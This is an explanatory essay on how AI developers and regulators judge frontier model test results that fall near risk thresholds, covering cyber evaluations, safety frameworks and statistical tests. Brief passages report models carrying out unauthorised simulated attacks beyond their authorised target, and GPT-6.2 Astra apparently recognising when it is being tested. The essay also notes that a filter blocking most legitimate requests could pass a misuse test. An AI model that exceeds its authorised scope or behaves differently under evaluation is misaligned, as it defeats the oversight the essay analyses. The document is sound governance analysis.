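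After the designation, OpenAI gave most users a restricted version of the model and selected testers a fuller one, rather than making a single release decision for people with very different uses for it. Lee County similarly divided its decision when it planned to evacuate its most exposed zone first. OpenAI's restrictions still hinder security researchers, who use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

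A capable model is more dangerous if it also attacks things it was told to leave alone, and two tests of this gave opposite results for Astra. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

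Sampling error is unlikely to explain a reversal that large. The two tests put the models in different situations, so a developer who saw only one could have wrongly predicted the result of the other. AISI's result shows that OpenAI's 0%, though a fair report of its own test, was not a safe estimate of how Astra behaves in general.

### Results since October

OpenAI released two further models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the system card, says OpenAI rated both as Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the new Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the Chrome and V8 test and the new Sol in 50.5%. Without the number of attempts, the three-point gap is little evidence that Astra performs better.

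Infobae also reported that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. The Critical rating is consistent with these results because its definition requires success against many hardened systems, not all of them. A heading in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accurately describes the evaluations as "used to inform the assessment" of Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests and accepted that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

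AISI had spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, while OpenAI's earlier models never did. The exact interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is 74% to 100%, much narrower than the intervals for Mythos Preview in the spring.

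The test is now too easy for success rates to distinguish these two models, though the older one was much slower. AISI had expected the simulated defences to hold for at least a few months. The network still had no security team watching for attacks, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so a criminal using the public version could succeed less than 74% of the time. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones.

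The system card also reports more signs than before that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when someone is testing it. If the model behaves differently in tests, more runs will not correct the result.

METR published new time horizons on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the new collection includes much longer tasks. It also reports, at second hand, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Longer tasks should make such estimates more reliable, but they don't by themselves settle how to count cheating.

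METR has also tried to measure the effect of automated research directly. Anthropic set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and in August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

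Anthropic's threshold is 2, which is inside both ranges. But the threshold refers to the speed-up that AI causes, and METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the total. If that means 80% of the extra progress, the figure to compare with the threshold is about 1.8, slightly below it. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold therefore depends as much on this judgement about causes as on the measured benchmark scores.

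Outsiders can check little of that judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

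## Written rules for AI results near a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions under their own written rules. Most leading developers have published such rules, called *safety frameworks*, and a European code now specifies what a framework should contain. When a result is close to a threshold, it matters who decides, which point in the range they use, who has to prove what, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive.

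### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Its part on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires providers that sign to define measurable *risk tiers* based on what models can do, and to explain how they will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A provider "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls these choices "go/no-go decisions".

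The judgement must include a *safety margin* for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, or that users get around the safeguards. This covers much more than sampling error. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments among the possible weaknesses of an assessment. The forecasters at Grand Forks had probably never calculated this accuracy for their outlooks.

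However, the code only requires the margin to be "appropriate" and doesn't specify a size or a required probability. Providers may express a risk as a probability distribution, but they may also use a word such as "moderate", and nobody can check whether a margin below "moderate" is large enough.

The provider must show that the risks are acceptable. If its tests are inconclusive, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again. But the provider judges whether its evidence is sufficient. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, normally receives the provider's report by the day of release. A provider acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one.

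### Three developers' frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for cyber capabilities. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Like the Critical level that OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra, High is defined by what a model can do, and the definition doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the model can do it.

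Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to harm instead. A model reaches its cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In statistics, "expected" means the average over all outcomes. That average can exceed a limit even when the middle estimate does not, as in the ash forecast. It is unclear from the wording whether Google DeepMind intends this technical meaning.

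Google DeepMind also sets alert levels below its thresholds, similar to the readiness trigger in Bangladesh. An alert gives the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, but it does not settle what to do if later tests are still inconclusive.

Anterola and colleagues quote both companies' definitions and note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. They add that Anthropic has no cyber threshold because it dropped the category in February 2026, after leaving it undefined in earlier versions.

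Anthropic's rules also changed in other ways. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This margin also had no number. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

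Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold for biological or chemical weapons "should make a strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Its separate commitments apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are following the recommendations too. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4.

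Anthropic's threshold for automated research combines two standards of proof. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, but it need only be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. The July policy does not require subtracting other causes of the speed-up, so METR's October estimate of about 2 does not need to be reduced to 1.8 before it is compared with the threshold. The comparison is still rough, because Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed significantly, rather than progress in the previous year.

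| | Who decides | Point in the range | Burden of proof | Inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | the provider | an "appropriate" margin, no number | provider must find the risk acceptable | no release until it does |
| OpenAI, cyber levels | OpenAI | none in the definitions | not assigned in the definitions | not covered by the definitions; OpenAI paused some work on Astra |
| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold | Google DeepMind | the average, if "expected" is meant technically | not assigned in the definition | alert levels give earlier warning |
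| Anthropic, weapons thresholds | Anthropic | none; harm must not become "significantly" more likely | developer must make a "strong argument" | recommendation not met, but no binding duty to pause alone |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not say clearly who could make or veto the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The scores cover the companies' written frameworks rather than their practice, and several of the frameworks have changed since.

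### A test with three outcomes

None of these documents specifies how a developer should compare an interval with a limit. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose templates for *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One of their patterns covers decisions to accept a risk based on a threshold. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 0.25 on the share of simulated attacks that get past the model's safeguards, and estimates that share at 0.18. If the safety case compares only these two numbers, the developer accepts the system.

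Whether that is justified depends on how many attacks the developer simulated. If 9 of 50 succeeded, the exact 95% confidence interval is 9% to 31%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit.

A test with three outcomes accounts for uncertainty in the result. The system passes if the whole uncertainty interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is "not determined".

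| Successful attacks | Estimate | 95% interval | Result against a limit of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 | 18% | 9% to 31% | not determined |
| 18 of 100 | 18% | 11% to 27% | not determined |
| 36 of 200 | 18% | 13% to 24% | pass |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% | not determined |
| 36 of 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% | fail |

The first three rows have the same estimate, but only the third has enough evidence for a pass. A system exactly at the limit passes this test at most 2.5% of the time.

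In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) applied a test of this kind to software that detects cars from laser scans. They chose a setting that kept false detections within a limit under one condition, such as clear weather, then tested whether the same setting still met the limit under another, such as rain.

The results depended on whether single frames or whole recordings counted as independent observations. With single frames, some settings clearly failed in rain or at long distances. But frames from the same drive resemble one another, so the frame count exaggerates the evidence. With whole recordings, neither of the two datasets was large enough to show that any target was met, and no setting clearly failed. Runs of an AI model on one simulated network raise the same problem.

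Some of the settings that met the limit after conditions changed did so by also rejecting most of the correct detections. An AI developer could similarly pass a misuse test with a filter that blocks most legitimate requests. Patel and Jung therefore report how many correct detections remain at each setting that meets the limit, and developers could report how many legitimate requests their filter allows when it passes.

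The required number of attempts rises steeply as the limit gets lower. If no attack succeeds, 13 independent attempts are enough to show that the rate is below 25%, but a limit of 1% requires 368 attempts and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,688. For the most serious harms, the acceptable rate is presumably nearer the low end, so most tests of a practical size will result in either a fail or "not determined".

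### When the release date arrives

A developer with an undetermined result can keep testing, treat the result as a failure, or release the model anyway.

More testing is worthwhile if the true rate is well below the limit. A system with a true rate of 18% needs about 155 runs to have an even chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 24% needs about 7,300. Runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy simulation cost $168 on average, so 7,300 would cost about $1.2 million. A large developer could afford that, but the results would cover only one simulation.

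The developer also has to decide in advance how often it will check the results. If it tests in batches and stops at the first pass, a system exactly at the limit has several chances to pass by luck. With two checks, the system's chance of passing could be nearly 5% instead of 2.5%.

The European code implies that "not determined" should be treated as a failure, and Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4. A provider may still be able to release the model after such a result. The code's examples of safeguards include releasing a model first to vetted users and widening access gradually as the provider monitors its use.

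If a company can release a model whenever the interval includes the limit, it has an incentive to test as little as possible. With two runs, the model can never fail against a limit of 25%, because even if both attacks succeed, the interval is 16% to 100%, which includes the limit.

The release date is also less fixed than the deadlines in emergency planning. Lee County could not control when a hurricane would arrive, but a company can usually postpone a launch, and the public cannot misuse the model before then. Delay has drawbacks, including lost revenue, benefits that users have to wait for, and perhaps a lead for a less careful competitor. These are reasons against delay, but they are not evidence that a model with an undetermined result is safe.

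Deadlines can reduce the attention a result gets. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that decisions are increasingly made under time pressure, and that a complete safety document no longer proves that anyone understands it, especially if AI helped to write it. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of why their understanding is sufficient, listing what they have not grasped and whether it matters. For an undetermined result, the list would have to include that they do not know which side of the limit the system is on. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested it with real decision-makers.

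### Are safety margins arbitrary?

Critics can object that if companies choose their own margins, they can make them small enough to permit any release. They can also object that if the margins are very large, no advanced model can ever be shown to be below a threshold, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between models.

The usual reply to the first point is that companies should set their criteria before they see the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners who design cyber tests, recommends agreeing on thresholds during the design phase, because disputes do much more damage once the results are in. It also recommends making thresholds clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has exceeded them.

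The European code only partly achieves this. A provider has to write its criteria into its framework, but it can confirm the framework as late as two weeks before releasing a model, when it probably already has most of the test results. It can also update the framework later. A provider could therefore still move a threshold after a bad result, but it would have to record the change and the reasons for it, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

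A company that leaves out the margin is still making an arbitrary choice. Comparing its best estimate directly with the limit sets the margin at zero, which under the cost-loss rule treats a false alarm as about as bad as a miss. That is hard to defend for biological weapons. If the company states a margin explicitly, outsiders can at least criticise it.

A fixed margin can still be a poor substitute for an interval, because the protection it gives depends on the number of runs. Suppose a developer with a limit of 25% leaves a 5-point margin, accepting any system with an estimate of 20% or less. A system whose true rate is exactly 25% then has a 26% chance of being accepted after 50 runs, but only a 6% chance after 200. FEMA's fixed 3 feet of extra levee height also gave very different levels of protection.

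The second objection, that precaution makes thresholds meaningless, is stronger when the required action is burdensome. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can lead to unnecessary restrictions on useful models, and that people may no longer trust the tests by the time a real danger appears. But if "not determined" leads only to a filter on a narrow range of requests, giving many models that result does little harm. Stopping a release should require stronger evidence or a much larger possible loss.

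### Proposals for a common minimum

If each company chooses its own thresholds, a company with strict ones may lose business to a company with lax ones. Anterola and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds, with a shared way of measuring them, that companies could exceed but not undercut. They calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack as

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. The extra harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all types of attack. They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, less for access limited to trusted users, and possibly more for a model that anyone can download and modify.

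In an invented example, 10,000 attempts a year succeed 2% of the time and each success causes $100,000 of harm, for a total of $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $45 million, so AI adds $25 million. If restricting the model to trusted users multiplies the added harm by 0.2, AI adds $5 million instead. This calculation measures the effects of the model's abilities and the company's safeguards in the same unit, which a capability threshold alone does not.

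But the answer is sensitive to its inputs. If AI raises the success rate to only 2.2%, it adds $13 million instead of $25 million, and no test with ten runs could distinguish 2.2% from 3%. Errors also multiply when an attack has several steps. If each of five steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, or two and a half times as often.

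Anterola and colleagues also start from an uncertain estimate of the world's current cybercrime losses, about $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 0.2% increase would add $1 billion, far less than the uncertainty in the total. They describe their values for attack volumes, success rates and release factors as illustrative, and say the calculation should inform where thresholds are set but not decide individual releases.

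The paper proposes no number for biological weapons because the evidence is "too thin to support a quantitative floor". It uses the model only to identify what evidence is missing, which seems right.

For automated AI research, they propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend and checking whether a new model departs from it, rather than estimating harm. They consider this compatible with the existing wording at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their cyber proposal has less existing wording to draw on. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

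### How often companies publish intervals

Outsiders cannot apply a three-outcome test or a common threshold if companies publish only single scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

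All three companies used versions of the same test of practical virology knowledge, but only Google DeepMind published labelled confidence intervals for it. Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, which the other two companies included. None of the three stated what evidence would show that its conclusions were wrong.

Three reports are too few to estimate how common intervals are across the industry. Reed and colleagues also chose some of the most detailed reports available, so typical reporting at the time was probably worse. The reports predate the checklist, and the study did not cover trials with human participants, such as Anthropic's trial of written plans.

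Publishing an interval would not have fixed every problem. On an easier version of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59%. On the recommended version, where a model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Adding more of the easier questions would have narrowed the intervals around 59%, but might never have revealed o3's improvement over o1.

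The European code now requires some of what these reports lacked. Signatories must give the AI Office details of their safety margins, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports to the Office, and only "as necessary".
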